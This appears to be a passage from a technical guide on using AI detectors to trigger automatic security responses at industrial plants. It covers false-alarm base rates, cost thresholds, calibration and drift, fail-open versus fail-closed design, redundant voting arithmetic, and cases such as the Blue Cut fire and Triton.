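Le and Stadler's monitor delivers packet counts every 30 seconds, which divides the day into 2,880 windows. Suppose a detector at the water plant flags 99% of the windows that contain an attack and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Suppose also that one window in 100,000 contains an attack. This is the base rate, meaning how often real threats occur among all the events the pipeline examines. The probability that an alarm is right is the share of real attacks among all alarms:

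P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

The detector raises about three false alarms a day, while an attack occurs about once in 35 days, so the plant has about 100 false alarms for every attack. If the pipeline reset a controller at each alarm, false alarms would interrupt the plant about three times a day.

Axelsson did this calculation in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for a small office network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be right. He concluded that a detector is limited much more by its false-alarm rate than by its ability to recognise attacks. The same is true at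 the water plant. Raising detection from 99% to 100% leaves the chance that an alarm is right at about 1%, but cutting false alarms tenfold raises it to 9%. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one window in 100,000.

Most of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates far above what he required, though a few came close. Those products are long gone, but any test can have the flaw he suspected in a large US evaluation. The evaluation varied the attacks between training and testing, but apparently not the normal traffic, which would make false alarms look rarer than they are in service. A detector tested on ordinary weeks at the water plant may never have been tested on the traffic from the annual replacement of a PLC.

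He cited research on power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. An automatic response pipeline keeps acting on alarms in the same way, however many have been false.

The base rate is usually a guess. One attack window in 100,000 could mean a half-minute attack every five weeks or an hour-long attack every 11 years, and few plants have the records to know which is closer, so the calculation is worth repeating with several values. The base rate can also change suddenly. If the authorities warn of a campaign against water utilities and the plant judges an attack ten times as likely as before, the share of alarms that are real rises from 1% to 9%.

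### Three alarms in a row

One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row before acting. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of false alarms in three given windows is 0.001³, or one in a billion, so such a run would occur about once in 950 years. The detector would still flag all three windows of an attack that lasted that long 97% of the time.

The calculation fails if the cause of the first false alarm is still present 30 seconds later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another because a faulty network card keeps sending odd traffic. The detector still raises three false alarms a day on average, but they now come in runs of about ten, twice a week. Since 81% of these runs reach a third alarm, the pipeline acts wrongly about 1.6 times a week instead of once in 950 years. An attacker who controls a sensor can also trigger the response by holding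 a false reading for 90 seconds.

NERC's *Incident Review* (January 2025) describes how such a counting rule failed on the US grid. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid. On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line. Protection equipment disconnected the line, then reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared, as such equipment normally does. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Data centres in the area counted these dips and were typically set to switch to backup power after three within a minute.

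When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid. It stayed off for hours because sites with this scheme have to reconnect by hand. The dips were real, but all of them came from one broken part, so the third added little evidence that the grid supply had become unreliable.

Evidence from a different source is much stronger than a repeated alarm. Suppose a separate check, such as comparing the program on a PLC with a stored copy, detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of windows without an attack. If its errors are unrelated to the detector's and both flag the same window, the chance of an attack rises from 1% with the detector alone to 47%.

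Waiting for three windows also takes 90 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for an intruder in the office network, but in the test-bed attack that Abbas and colleagues described, the tank had less than seven seconds left when the alarm sounded.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

A 47% chance of an attack is ample for blocking a visitor's laptop and may be too little for shutting off the water. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the harm it would do if the pipeline waited, and C the cost of the action. Acting costs C whether or not there is a threat. Waiting costs L only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × L. The pipeline should act when:

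p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

This assumes that the action stops the threat completely. If it works only 60% of the time, the benefit shrinks to 0.6 × p × L, and a threshold of 30% becomes 50%.

Under this rule, each response has its own threshold. Suppose an intrusion would do 500 units of harm. Blocking an unknown laptop does 1 unit of harm, so it is worthwhile when the chance of an intrusion is above 0.2%, and a single alarm with a 1% chance of being right is enough. Resetting a PLC at a busy hour might do 50 units of harm, which puts the threshold at 10%, so the same alarm should only trigger a message to the operator. A product with one sensitivity setting for all its responses cannot apply both thresholds.

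Engineers who find it hard to put numbers on C and L may find it easier to say how many needless resets they would accept to stop one real attack. A threshold of 1% means accepting up to 99, and a threshold of 30% just over two.

### The rule applied to the two-tank plant

Every 30 seconds, Le and Stadler's system chooses whether to do nothing, reset one of three supervisory computers, reset one of two tank processes, or reset everything at once, which carries a penalty of 12. It uses a particle filter to turn the six packet counts into probabilities. The filter keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network, such as "workstation exploited, both tanks normal". At each interval it updates every guess with a model of what the attacker does next, then gives more weight to guesses that fit the new counts. If the workstation is exploited in 150 of the resulting 500 guesses, the estimated probability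 is 30%.

The 30% threshold in the paper's simple rule for tank processes is C ÷ L, a reset cost of 3 divided by a corruption cost of 10. The same rule gives an odd result for a supervisory computer, where a reset costs 2 but an exploited computer costs only 1.5. Even if the filter put the probability that an intruder had taken over the computer at 100%, the rule would call for a reset only if there was also more than a 25% chance that the intruder had learned how to control the PLCs from it.

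This is because the rule counts the harm of only one interval. An intruder who stays for two intervals does 3 units of harm, which is already more than the cost of the reset, and will probably use the time to reach the tanks. If the damage lasts n intervals, the threshold becomes C ÷ (L × n). The table applies this to resetting a tank process and shows what happens if the true cost of the reset is higher than the 3 units Le and Stadler assigned.

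| True cost of the reset | Damage lasts 30 seconds | Damage lasts 5 minutes | Damage lasts 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reset above 30% | Above 3% | Above 0.3% |
| 30 | Never | Above 30% | Above 3% |
| 300 | Never | Never | Above 30% |

The right column depends on how long the damage would continue before the plant had another good chance to stop it. Waiting would add one interval of damage if the next packet counts settled the question, but might add many if they were just as ambiguous. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024), a thesis from the same Swedish university, KTH, treats the timing of a response as an optimal stopping problem. At every step, the defender either acts or watches a little longer, weighing the value of more evidence against the harm done in the meantime.

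The right row depends on what a reset does to the plant, and misjudging this can reverse the decision. Suppose the detector with about three false alarms a day and one attack every 35 days protects a tank process, and each attack would corrupt that process for 50 minutes, causing 1,000 units of harm. A pipeline that resets the process at every alarm prevents about 29 units of harm a day. If each reset causes 3 units of harm, the needless resets cause about 9 units a day, so automatic action is worthwhile. If a reset actually causes 30 units, because pressure falls in part of the town while the pump restarts, the needless resets cause 86 units a day, three times the harm the pipeline prevents.

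Le and Stadler chose their costs to prioritize the process and discourage unnecessary resets, and did not measure them at a plant. Their model also assumes that every action takes effect at once, so it ignores the minutes a pump takes to restart. They plan to add safety constraints only later, when they test the method on an industrial test bed. Under a cost rule, a large enough L can justify any action, even restarting both tanks during a fire, whereas a constraint would forbid that restart whatever the probability of an attack.

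Their results do show the value of estimating the state of the network before choosing an action. They trained two other policies directly on packet counts, one on the latest interval and one on the latest four, and both did worse than the policy that used the particle filter. The longer history tended to worsen performance. As Pogorelec points out, an operator's console could show the filter's probabilities without any learned policy. This may be the most useful part of the study for a plant that is not ready for automatic resets.

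### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, but most detectors produce scores that are not probabilities. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a language model that labels traffic as an attack with a confidence of 0.87. Unless somebody has checked, operators cannot assume that the model is correct for 87% of the traffic it labels with that confidence. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is correct.

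To calibrate a detector, engineers collect windows of data whose true cause they know, group them by score, and count the attacks in each group. If 200 windows scored between 0.8 and 0.9 and only 30 were attacks, the pipeline should treat a score in that range as a 15% chance of an attack. Calibration is difficult because a plant has few real attacks to count and must rely mostly on staged ones.

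Staged data introduces the base-rate problem again. Suppose the supplier calibrated its detector on a data set in which half the records were attacks, and a window at the water plant scores 0.99. Among the supplier's records with that score, attacks outnumbered harmless records by 99 to 1. At the plant, where only one window in 100,000 is an attack, the odds of an attack at that score are about 99 to 100,000, which is a probability of about 0.1%. The detector was perfectly calibrated for the supplier's data, but its score overstates the probability of an attack at the plant by a factor of about 1,000.

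A detector that ranks alarms well may still produce confidence scores that are unsuitable for triggering automatic action at a fixed threshold. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) multiplied a detector's confidence scores by 1.15 to imitate overconfidence, and the quality of a ranking based on confidence alone fell by only 0.13%. Multiplying every score by the same number hardly changes their order, so an analyst who works through the list from the top would barely notice. But it would raise a score of 0.28 to 0.32, and an automatic pipeline with a threshold of 0.3 would start resetting machines in response to alarms it had previously ignored.

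Conformal prediction offers a way to set a threshold with a guarantee, without assuming that the scores are probabilities. Li applies it to intrusion detectors built on language models. The engineer sets aside labelled examples that the model has not trained on, and calculates for each one how badly the model did:

s = 1 − (the score the model gave to the correct label)

With 999 examples and a tolerated error of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th smallest value of s. For each new window, the software keeps every label whose s is no higher than the cut-off. It may keep "attack" alone, "normal" alone, both, or neither. If new traffic resembles the examples, the software keeps the correct label at least 95% of the time. A pipeline could act only when the software keeps "attack" alone, and pass unclear cases to a person.

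However, the guarantee covers all traffic taken together, and almost all of it is normal, so a detector could misjudge every attack and still meet the guarantee. An error rate of 5% also allows the software to drop the correct label in 144 of the day's 2,880 windows, and each of those could lead to a wrong action. The method is a good way to find cases that the model cannot judge, but it does not replace the base-rate calculation.

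### When the plant changes

Calibration goes out of date when new firmware, a new pump or a different shift pattern changes normal traffic and scores that used to be rare become common. Researchers call this concept drift. If a software update makes the HMIs poll the PLCs twice as often, the false-alarm rate might go from 0.1% to 2%, and the plant would have 58 false alarms a day instead of three, even though nobody had changed the threshold.

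Barrett, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FIRCE*, describe a system that detects drift without needing labels for new traffic. It compares the model's confidence in each new prediction with its confidence on earlier, labelled data. When too many predictions are unusually uncertain, the system retrains the model on recent traffic and recalibrates it. It checks traffic in batches, halving their size when drift is frequent so that it reacts sooner, and enlarging them when drift is rare. The researchers tested it on traffic from ten consumer devices under staged attacks, a much more varied setting than most control networks.

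A plant should be careful about recalibrating the threshold automatically. An attacker who changes traffic slowly can get the recalibrated system to accept his activity, as he could with a detector that retrains every week. Recalibration can also change the point at which a pump stops, so an engineer should approve each new threshold as he would a change to a PLC program.

Drift detectors also raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five of them under continuous monitoring and found that several raised frequent alarms when nothing had changed. It also found that the population stability index, a widely used measure, raised alarms almost constantly on batches of fewer than about 200 samples. At one sample every 30 seconds, the water plant would need 100 minutes to collect 200 samples.

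Frequent testing is part of the cause. If the plant tests each of the six packet counts once an hour and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, it will get about seven false drift alarms a day. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of daily tests, here 144. This limits false drift alarms to at most one day in 20, but real drift must then be larger for the software to detect it. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* reports the same trade-off in its experiments.

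Some drift is easy to predict. Engineers know when they will install new firmware, and can suspend disruptive automatic actions until they have remeasured the false-alarm rate.

### An attacker who knows the threshold

An attacker who learns where the threshold lies can stay just below it. Under the single-interval rule, the intruder on the workstation triggers no response unless he starts learning how to control the PLCs. If he can keep the estimated probability of a corrupted tank at 29%, the rule never resets the process, even though the expected harm grows by 2.9 units every 30 seconds and exceeds the harm from a reset within a minute.

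The pipeline can add up the expected harm over time instead of judging each interval alone. It subtracts a small allowance from each interval, so that ordinary uncertainty doesn't accumulate, and acts when the total passes the harm a reset would cause. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum test. With an allowance of 0.1 units, an attacker who holds the probability at 29% triggers a reset after two intervals, and has to keep it below 1% to avoid one altogether. The drawback is that persistent harmless faults also add up, so a faulty network card that kept the probability at 5% would trigger a reset after four minutes.

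An attacker can also alter traffic to lower its score. Li tested this on three network datasets by changing features the sender controls, such as the number and size of packets. A cut-off set on unaltered traffic no longer met the guaranteed error rate. Setting it on traffic altered in the same way restored the guarantee, but only against attackers who behaved as expected. An attacker who could repeatedly query the model's score and adjust traffic in response still reduced the share of correct results by up to 19 percentage points.

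Li then removed every feature the attacker could change and every feature calculated from those. None of 180 attack attempts on the resulting detectors changed the model's input. Removing the features reduced accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points, which at the water plant's base rate could mean hundreds of additional false alarms a day. The method would also be hard to apply to a monitor like Le and Stadler's, because an intruder in the right part of the network can raise any of its six counts by sending packets.

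Keeping the threshold and the scores confidential helps, particularly against an attacker who needs many queries. But the same attacker may prefer to push the score above the threshold so that the automatic response causes the damage. The best protection against this is a response that does little harm when it is wrong.

### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California led many solar inverters to disconnect from the grid because they shared a badly chosen threshold. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid, and these were set to disconnect automatically when a measurement crossed a fixed limit. No AI or attacker was involved.

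At 11:45 a.m. the Blue Cut fire caused a short circuit between two conductors of a 500,000-volt line. The line's protection worked as designed and cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds. The grid lost 1,178 MW of solar generation even though the fault did not cut off any solar plants, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

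About 700 MW of this came from inverters that miscalculated the grid's frequency. The US grid runs at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz), and these inverters were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds if the frequency fell to 57 Hz. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage and shifted its timing, which can register as a large change in frequency when an inverter calculates frequency from a tiny stretch of the wave. The actual frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 Hz.

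The inverters acted after ten milliseconds, before they had measured a full cycle, which lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz. Manufacturers later played recordings of the fault into their inverters, and one model did calculate a frequency close to the 57 Hz limit. Most of the remaining loss, about 450 MW, came from inverters that paused because the voltage had dropped and took about two minutes to return to full output.

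The 10-millisecond setting came from a misunderstanding. A NERC standard listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz or less. This allowed generators to disconnect at that point if necessary to protect their equipment, but manufacturers read it as a requirement. Once the utility and the grid operator knew what to look for, they found ten more losses of this kind by May 2017, including three later on the day of the fire.

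The manufacturer and the grid operator agreed on a delay of five seconds before an inverter disconnects for low frequency, and two seconds for high frequency. Five seconds is about 120 times as long as the fault lasted. The delay was a good remedy because the false measurement ended with the fault, while a real drop in frequency would have persisted. It would not have prevented a disconnection if a faulty sensor had kept reporting 57 Hz.

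The frequency problem did not recur when another fire caused two faults in October 2017, but the grid still lost about 900 MW of solar generation. NERC and WECC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) explains that most of the inverters that disconnected had reacted to a voltage spike lasting less than one cycle. Their voltage limit was also instantaneous, and many owners had again treated the edge of the permitted range as the point at which they had to disconnect. Engineers had corrected the frequency threshold but left a similar one for voltage. A plant that finds one badly set limit should check every other limit that acts on an unfiltered measurement.

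Turning these lessons into binding rules took years. In July 2025 the US energy regulator, FERC, approved new standards in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025). They require wind and solar generators to stay connected during voltage and frequency disturbances, according to FERC's summary.

Data centres have since repeated the pattern on a larger scale. On 22 July 2026 a line in northern Virginia failed. Its protection cleared the fault normally, but about 3,800 MW of data centres disconnected, the largest such event that the regional grid operator, PJM, has had. The first automatic disconnections raised the voltage, which triggered a second wave of 1,099 MW.

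Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by an engineer who designs power systems for data centres, argues that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to batteries costs a single site almost nothing, while losing power to its computers costs it a great deal, so C ÷ L is tiny and a sensitive threshold makes sense. But companies copied the same designs from site to site, and nobody's calculation included the harm to the grid when thousands of sites switched at once.

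A water company that runs one product at one threshold in 20 pumping stations could underestimate the harm of an automatic shutdown if it assesses each station separately. Stopping one station may do little harm because its neighbours can maintain the pressure. If a faulty update or a shared data feed can stop all 20 at once, the company has to account for the loss of those neighbours when it sets the threshold.

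## Deciding what happens when the AI fails

A threshold only works while the model is producing scores, and the model can stop if a server loses power, software hangs, or the link to a cloud service drops during an attack. Engineers have to decide in advance what the pumps, breakers and network connections will do when that happens, because there may be no time to decide then.

### Fail open and fail closed

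A protective function fails open if the service or traffic it guards continues unprotected when the function stops working. It fails closed if the service or traffic stops.

| Device | Fail open (the service carries on) | Fail closed (the service stops) |
|---|---|---|
| Network filter | All traffic passes uninspected | No traffic passes |
| Door lock | The door unlocks | The door stays locked |
| Valve on a supply pipe | The valve opens and water flows | The valve shuts |
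| Circuit breaker | The breaker stays closed and current flows | The breaker opens and current stops |

Failing open and failing closed can both do harm. A filter that fails closed blocks all traffic, which keeps intruders out of the control network but also stops an engineer's commands from reaching a PLC. A door that fails open, unlocking in a power cut, lets people escape from a fire but also lets thieves in.

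The breaker row is the one people misunderstand. An open breaker stops current, whereas an open valve lets water through, so a breaker that opens when its controller fails cuts off the supply. Even for valves, "fail open" describes only the position. A valve on a cooling line should usually open on failure, while one on a fuel line should usually shut. A specification is clearer if it states the result, such as "if the AI stops, the breaker stays closed and customers keep their supply".

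Neither design takes effect unless something detects the failure. The usual device is a watchdog, a separate timer that the AI has to reset at regular intervals. If the AI works from packet counts that arrive every 30 seconds, and the watchdog waits for three missed results, the watchdog takes 90 seconds to detect a crash. It also doesn't detect a model that answers on time but always reports "normal". Operators could expose that failure by occasionally disconnecting the model's outputs and feeding it a recorded attack.

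A silent failure contributed to the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America. *Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2010) describes a unit that was supposed to send readings to the control room. It had two power supplies in case one failed, but a voltage rise in the ground at the site disabled both. The unit's self-monitoring raised no alarm, so the operators did not know it had failed.

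### Dependability and security in power protection

Engineers who design protective relays have long faced a similar choice. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) divides a relay's reliability into dependability and security. Dependability is the degree of certainty that the relay will operate when it should, for example when there is a short circuit on its own line. Security, which here doesn't mean cybersecurity, is the degree of certainty that the relay will not operate when it shouldn't, such as by disconnecting a healthy line because of a short circuit elsewhere.

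Setting a relay's sensitivity involves the same trade-off as setting an AI model's threshold. A more sensitive relay is usually more dependable, meaning it trips when it should, but less secure, meaning it is more likely to trip when it shouldn't. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) warns that needless disconnections can also threaten the stability of the grid.

Relays trip needlessly more often than they fail to trip. Schweitzer and colleagues cite 18 months of records from one utility in which needless trips outnumbered failures to trip by about five to one. In *NERC MISOPS*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Sticht also found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of reported errors in North American protection systems. This doesn't prove that engineers set the relays badly. A relay can trip needlessly at any time but can fail to trip only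 during a fault, and some needless trips may be worth accepting because a fault that continues can destroy a transformer.

A needless shutdown, or spurious trip, can also be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, lecture notes based on their reliability textbook, point out that shutdowns and restarts strain equipment and can lead to accidents. They give the example of an airbag that inflates during normal driving. Inflating is what the airbag is designed to do in a crash, so what counts as a "safe state" depends on the situation.

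### Calculating missed and spurious trips

Redundant channels can reduce both errors. A channel is a complete chain of sensor, logic and output that can signal a trip. Engineers abbreviate the voting rules as 1oo1 (one-out-of-one), 1oo2, 2oo2 and 2oo3. A 2oo3 system, for example, trips when at least two of its three channels signal a trip.

A dangerous failure leaves a channel unable to trip, and it stays hidden until the next test. If such failures occur at a rate λ and the time between tests is τ, the chance that a single channel fails this way between two tests is about λτ. The failure stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the channel is out of action for a fraction λτ ÷ 2 of the time, which is also the chance that it misses a danger.

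A 1oo2 system fails to trip only if both channels have failed. The chance of that at time t after a test is (λt)², which averages (λτ)² ÷ 3 over the test interval τ. In a 2oo2 system, either channel's failure blocks the trip, so the average chance is λτ, twice that of a single channel. A 2oo3 system fails if any of its three pairs of channels has failed, so the average chance is 3 × (λτ)² ÷ 3 = (λτ)².

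Let s be the rate at which one channel falsely calls for a trip, and r the repair time. With 1oo2, a false call from either channel trips the system, so the spurious trip rate is 2s. With 2oo2, one channel must make a false call and the other must do the same before the first is repaired, so the rate is 2s × sr. With 2oo3, any of the three channels can make the first false call and either of the other two can make the second, so the rate is 3s × 2sr.

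The table uses a dangerous failure rate of 0.000001 per hour, a spurious rate of 0.00001 per hour, yearly tests (every 8,760 hours) and a 24-hour repair time.

| Voting | Chance of a missed trip | Result | Rate of spurious trips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ ÷ 2 | 1 in 228 | s | Once in 11 years |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)² ÷ 3 | 1 in 39,000 | 2s | Once in 6 years |
| 2oo2 | λτ | 1 in 114 | 2s²r | Once in 24,000 years |
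| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 1 in 13,000 | 6s²r | Once in 7,900 years |

The result for 1oo2 matches the 2.56 × 10⁻⁵ in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, which uses the same failure rate and test interval. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out an international safety standard's fuller formulas, which also include repair time. Including a 24-hour repair raises the calculated chances of a missed trip by less than 2%.

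Compared with a single channel, a 1oo2 arrangement, in which either of two channels can trip the system, makes missed trips about 170 times rarer but spurious trips twice as frequent. With 2oo2, where both channels must agree, spurious trips almost disappear but missed trips double. Of the three, only 2oo3, where two of three channels must agree, reduces both errors, so it is popular where both have serious consequences. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that protecting a power line would cost about $21,000 for a basic scheme, $37,000 for two redundant schemes and $50,000 for a two-out-of-three vote, assuming the site already had the batteries, communication links and measuring equipment.

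Repairs can undo much of the benefit. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a 1oo2 system takes a month to repair. If the plant keeps running with both channels switched off for that month, the repair adds 1.46 × 10⁻³ to the chance of a missed trip, 57 times the original figure. If the plant leaves the healthy channel on, the repair adds only 3.68 × 10⁻⁵.

Voting among channels also cannot protect against the failure of a part that they all act through. In Schweitzer and colleagues' calculation, breakers that failed to interrupt the current caused almost all the missed trips that remained with two redundant schemes, so adding a third relay hardly reduced them. Similarly, if three channels stop the inlet pump through one electrical switch, none of them can stop it when that switch fails.

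The formulas describe worn parts and faulty electronics, so their results don't apply to an AI detector. The water plant's detector raises about three false alarms a day, which is more than 10,000 times the spurious rate in the table.

### When all the channels fail together

The figure of one spurious trip in 7,900 years assumes that the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure disables several at once, for example when a flood reaches every sensor or an engineer enters the same wrong setting three times. Reliability engineers often call the share of failures that are common-cause β. For a 2oo3 system, the chance of a missed trip becomes:

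((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ ÷ 2

The second term treats the common causes as a single extra channel whose failure blocks the trip. If β is 10%, the chance of a missed trip rises from 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 2,000, and common causes account for about seven-eighths of that chance. If 10% of false calls also have a common cause, spurious trips go from once in 7,900 years to once in 113 years. Adding a fourth channel would barely help, because the common-cause failures would remain.

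Schweitzer and colleagues show that ordinary shared equipment has the same effect. They combined failure rates for relays, breakers, batteries, wiring and communication links to compare ways of protecting a transmission line. Some rates came from field data and others were estimates.

| Protection of the line | Faults missed | Unwanted trips |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scheme | 1 in 390 | Once in 43 years |
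| Two schemes, either can trip | 1 in 6,000 | Once in 37 years |
| Two out of three, nothing shared | 1 in 6,300 | Once in 1,090 years |
| Two out of three, but two share power, communications and measuring transformers | 1 in 680 | Once in 98 years |

Sharing those parts removed most of the benefit of voting. Design and settings errors common to all the relays also greatly increased the share of faults missed by the fully separate voting scheme, to about 1 in 850. Careful reviews and thorough testing before service lowered that to about 1 in 3,800.

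Schweitzer and colleagues doubt the value of buying from two manufacturers, a popular remedy, because different makers may use the same chips and engineers who have to learn two products make more mistakes in the settings. The researchers work for a relay manufacturer, so they have an interest in the question, and the failures they counted were accidents. The case for using two products is stronger against an attacker who has found a flaw in one of them.

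Three copies of one AI model are much more likely to fail together than three relays. If the copies run on separate servers, voting protects against a server crash. But given the same data, the copies will make the same mistake. For errors of judgement, β is therefore effectively 100%, and the formula above gives the single-channel result of λτ ÷ 2. The rate of spurious trips is also that of a single channel.

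Models from different suppliers may have fewer weaknesses in common, but perhaps still more than a buyer hopes, because both suppliers may have used the same public training data or started from the same base model. Both detectors may also take their data from the same network monitor. A device that works on a different principle, such as a float switch, complements an AI detector better than a second AI model does.

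An attacker who controls all the channels can choose when they fail, so the calculation, which is based on rare, random failures, no longer applies. The chance of a missed or spurious trip at the chosen moment is close to 100%, however many channels there are.

### How attackers can exploit each choice

Suppose the filter between the office and control networks is down for eight hours a year and fails open. An intruder who makes one attempt a year at a random time has a chance of 8 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.1%, of finding it down. If he can crash the filter himself, perhaps with a malformed packet or more traffic than it can process, he can get through to the control network whenever he likes.

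If the filter fails closed, an attacker who crashes it cannot get through, but he stops all the traffic it carries. If the control room reaches the PLCs through that filter, the operators can no longer monitor the tanks. The attacker can cause this without knowing anything about pumps or controllers.

A fail-closed system is easier to exploit, because an attacker only has to crash the AI to cause an interruption. With a fail-open system, the attacker still has to take another step after the crash, but that step may do far more harm than an interruption. Plant staff have to judge which risk is worse for each function, and they can use both designs. For example, a filter could fail closed for traffic from the office and fail open for a short, fixed list of connections between the operators' screens and the PLCs. A simple network switch could carry those connections without the AI.

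The Triton malware attacked a system designed to fail closed. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), it targeted the safety instrumented system of a Saudi petrochemical refinery in August 2017. In findings quoted in CircleID's *Triton cyberattack causes disruption to critical infrastructure* (2017), FireEye, the security company that reported the malware, said the attacker had gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers and tried to load his own code onto them. Some of the controllers entered a failed safe state and shut down the process.

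These controllers had three processors running the same logic, so that one could fail without disabling the protection. This redundancy doesn't stop someone who can reprogram all three. But the controllers also compared the code in their processors, and Packet Storm's *Hackers use Triton malware to shut down plant, industrial systems* quotes FireEye's finding that the shutdown began when this comparison failed. FireEye believed the attacker wanted to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident.

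If the attacker's code had loaded cleanly, the refinery might have kept running with safety controllers that he could switch off. He could then have pushed the process into a dangerous state with nothing to stop it. The shutdown prevented that and led the owner to investigate and discover the malware. If the controllers had failed open, the intrusion might have gone unnoticed.

But an attacker who only wanted to stop the refinery would have succeeded with the same faulty code. Triton strongly supports failing closed where the alternative is an explosion or a toxic release, but less so where the stoppage itself endangers people. It is also a reason to investigate an unexplained trip before restarting, since the trip may be the only sign of an intruder.

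### Other ways to keep running

When its AI fails, a plant usually has other options besides running unprotected or shutting down. The simplest is to hold the last state, leaving every pump and valve as it was. This avoids a sudden change, but the process keeps moving. For example, if tank 1 takes in 100 m³ of water an hour and delivers 40, its level rises by 1.2 m an hour. With one metre of room left, holding the inlet pump at that setting is safe for 50 minutes. If demand falls to 10 m³ an hour at night, the limit drops to 33 minutes.

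Holding therefore needs a time limit based on the worst case, and something else has to take over when that limit expires. Holding is also a poor choice if the AI may have been misled before it failed, because it preserves whatever the AI last did.

Running at reduced output slows the process and gives people longer to react. If the plant cuts the inflow to 50 m³ an hour, the level rises by only 0.2 m an hour and the same metre of room lasts five hours. The right output depends on demand. If demand reaches 90 m³ an hour on a hot morning, the tank would lose 0.8 m an hour instead, so engineers should work out reduced settings for different times of day.

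Disconnecting from outside networks, often called islanding, keeps the process running while cutting off an intruder who depends on a remote connection. It also cuts off remote engineers, suppliers' support and any AI that runs in the cloud, so a plant with cloud-based threat detection would lose that detection just when it suspected an attack. Before relying on islanding, the plant should unplug the outside link on a quiet day and see what stops, because something unexpected, such as a software licence check, may depend on it.

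Returning to conventional automation is often the best first fallback. At the water plant, the PLC can go back to its own control loop and hold each tank at a fixed level, as it did before the AI was installed. The change is immediate and predictable, and it needs no extra staff. This works only if the AI was added to the PLC's program without replacing it. The old settings must also still suit the plant, which is uncertain if the AI has been adjusting them for a few years. And if the attacker has reprogrammed the PLC itself, as in Stuxnet, the plant cannot fall back on it.

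The last option before a shutdown is manual operation, with people reading gauges and turning valves.

### Could the plant run by hand?

Many emergency plans assume that a facility could keep running in manual mode. In 2026, the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central control systems. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% said they were fully capable, while 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know.

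Security executives were much more confident in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. Of these, 62% expected to manage temporarily with manual controls, and 38% expected to run indefinitely on islanded systems. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS did not say how many executives responded. Seven vendors, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks, sponsored the research.

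Earlier SANS surveys were more encouraging. In 2023, the SANS Institute reported that 56% of organisations had practised a documented plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports that 61% of water utilities had tested manual operation and confirmed that it worked, while 39% could not do it or were unsure. The 2026 figure probably differs more because of the question than because of any decline, since a crew may well be able to run a plant by hand for an afternoon's exercise but not for two days and nights.

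Forty-eight hours may not be long enough. According to Hinton, 31% of the ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey put the facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. The survey covers all kinds of systems, so not all of these outages involved a control room, but a 48-hour manual plan would have been too short for any of them.

A plant can check its emergency plan by counting the people it would need. Suppose a water company has 20 pumping stations and someone has to visit each of them every 50 minutes to prevent an overflow. If a visit takes 15 minutes including the drive, one round takes 300 minutes of work, so the company needs six people on the road at all times. With three shifts a day, that is 18 people, before allowing for illness or days off. A company with only eight people who know the valves cannot sustain this. It could run at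 reduced output so that the tanks need fewer visits, or fit simple float switches at the stations that overflow fastest.

Experience is another limit. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. Plant managers and frontline operators would have to run the plant by hand, yet executives reported that only 58% of exercise programmes required them to take part, compared with 83% for office IT security.

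The survey's low figure means that a plant should not rely on manual operation as the fallback for an AI failure until its own staff have kept the process running manually, both by day and at night. Manual operation is still worth pursuing, but until then conventional automation should come first, and the plan should include a safe way to stop.

### Starting points for four systems

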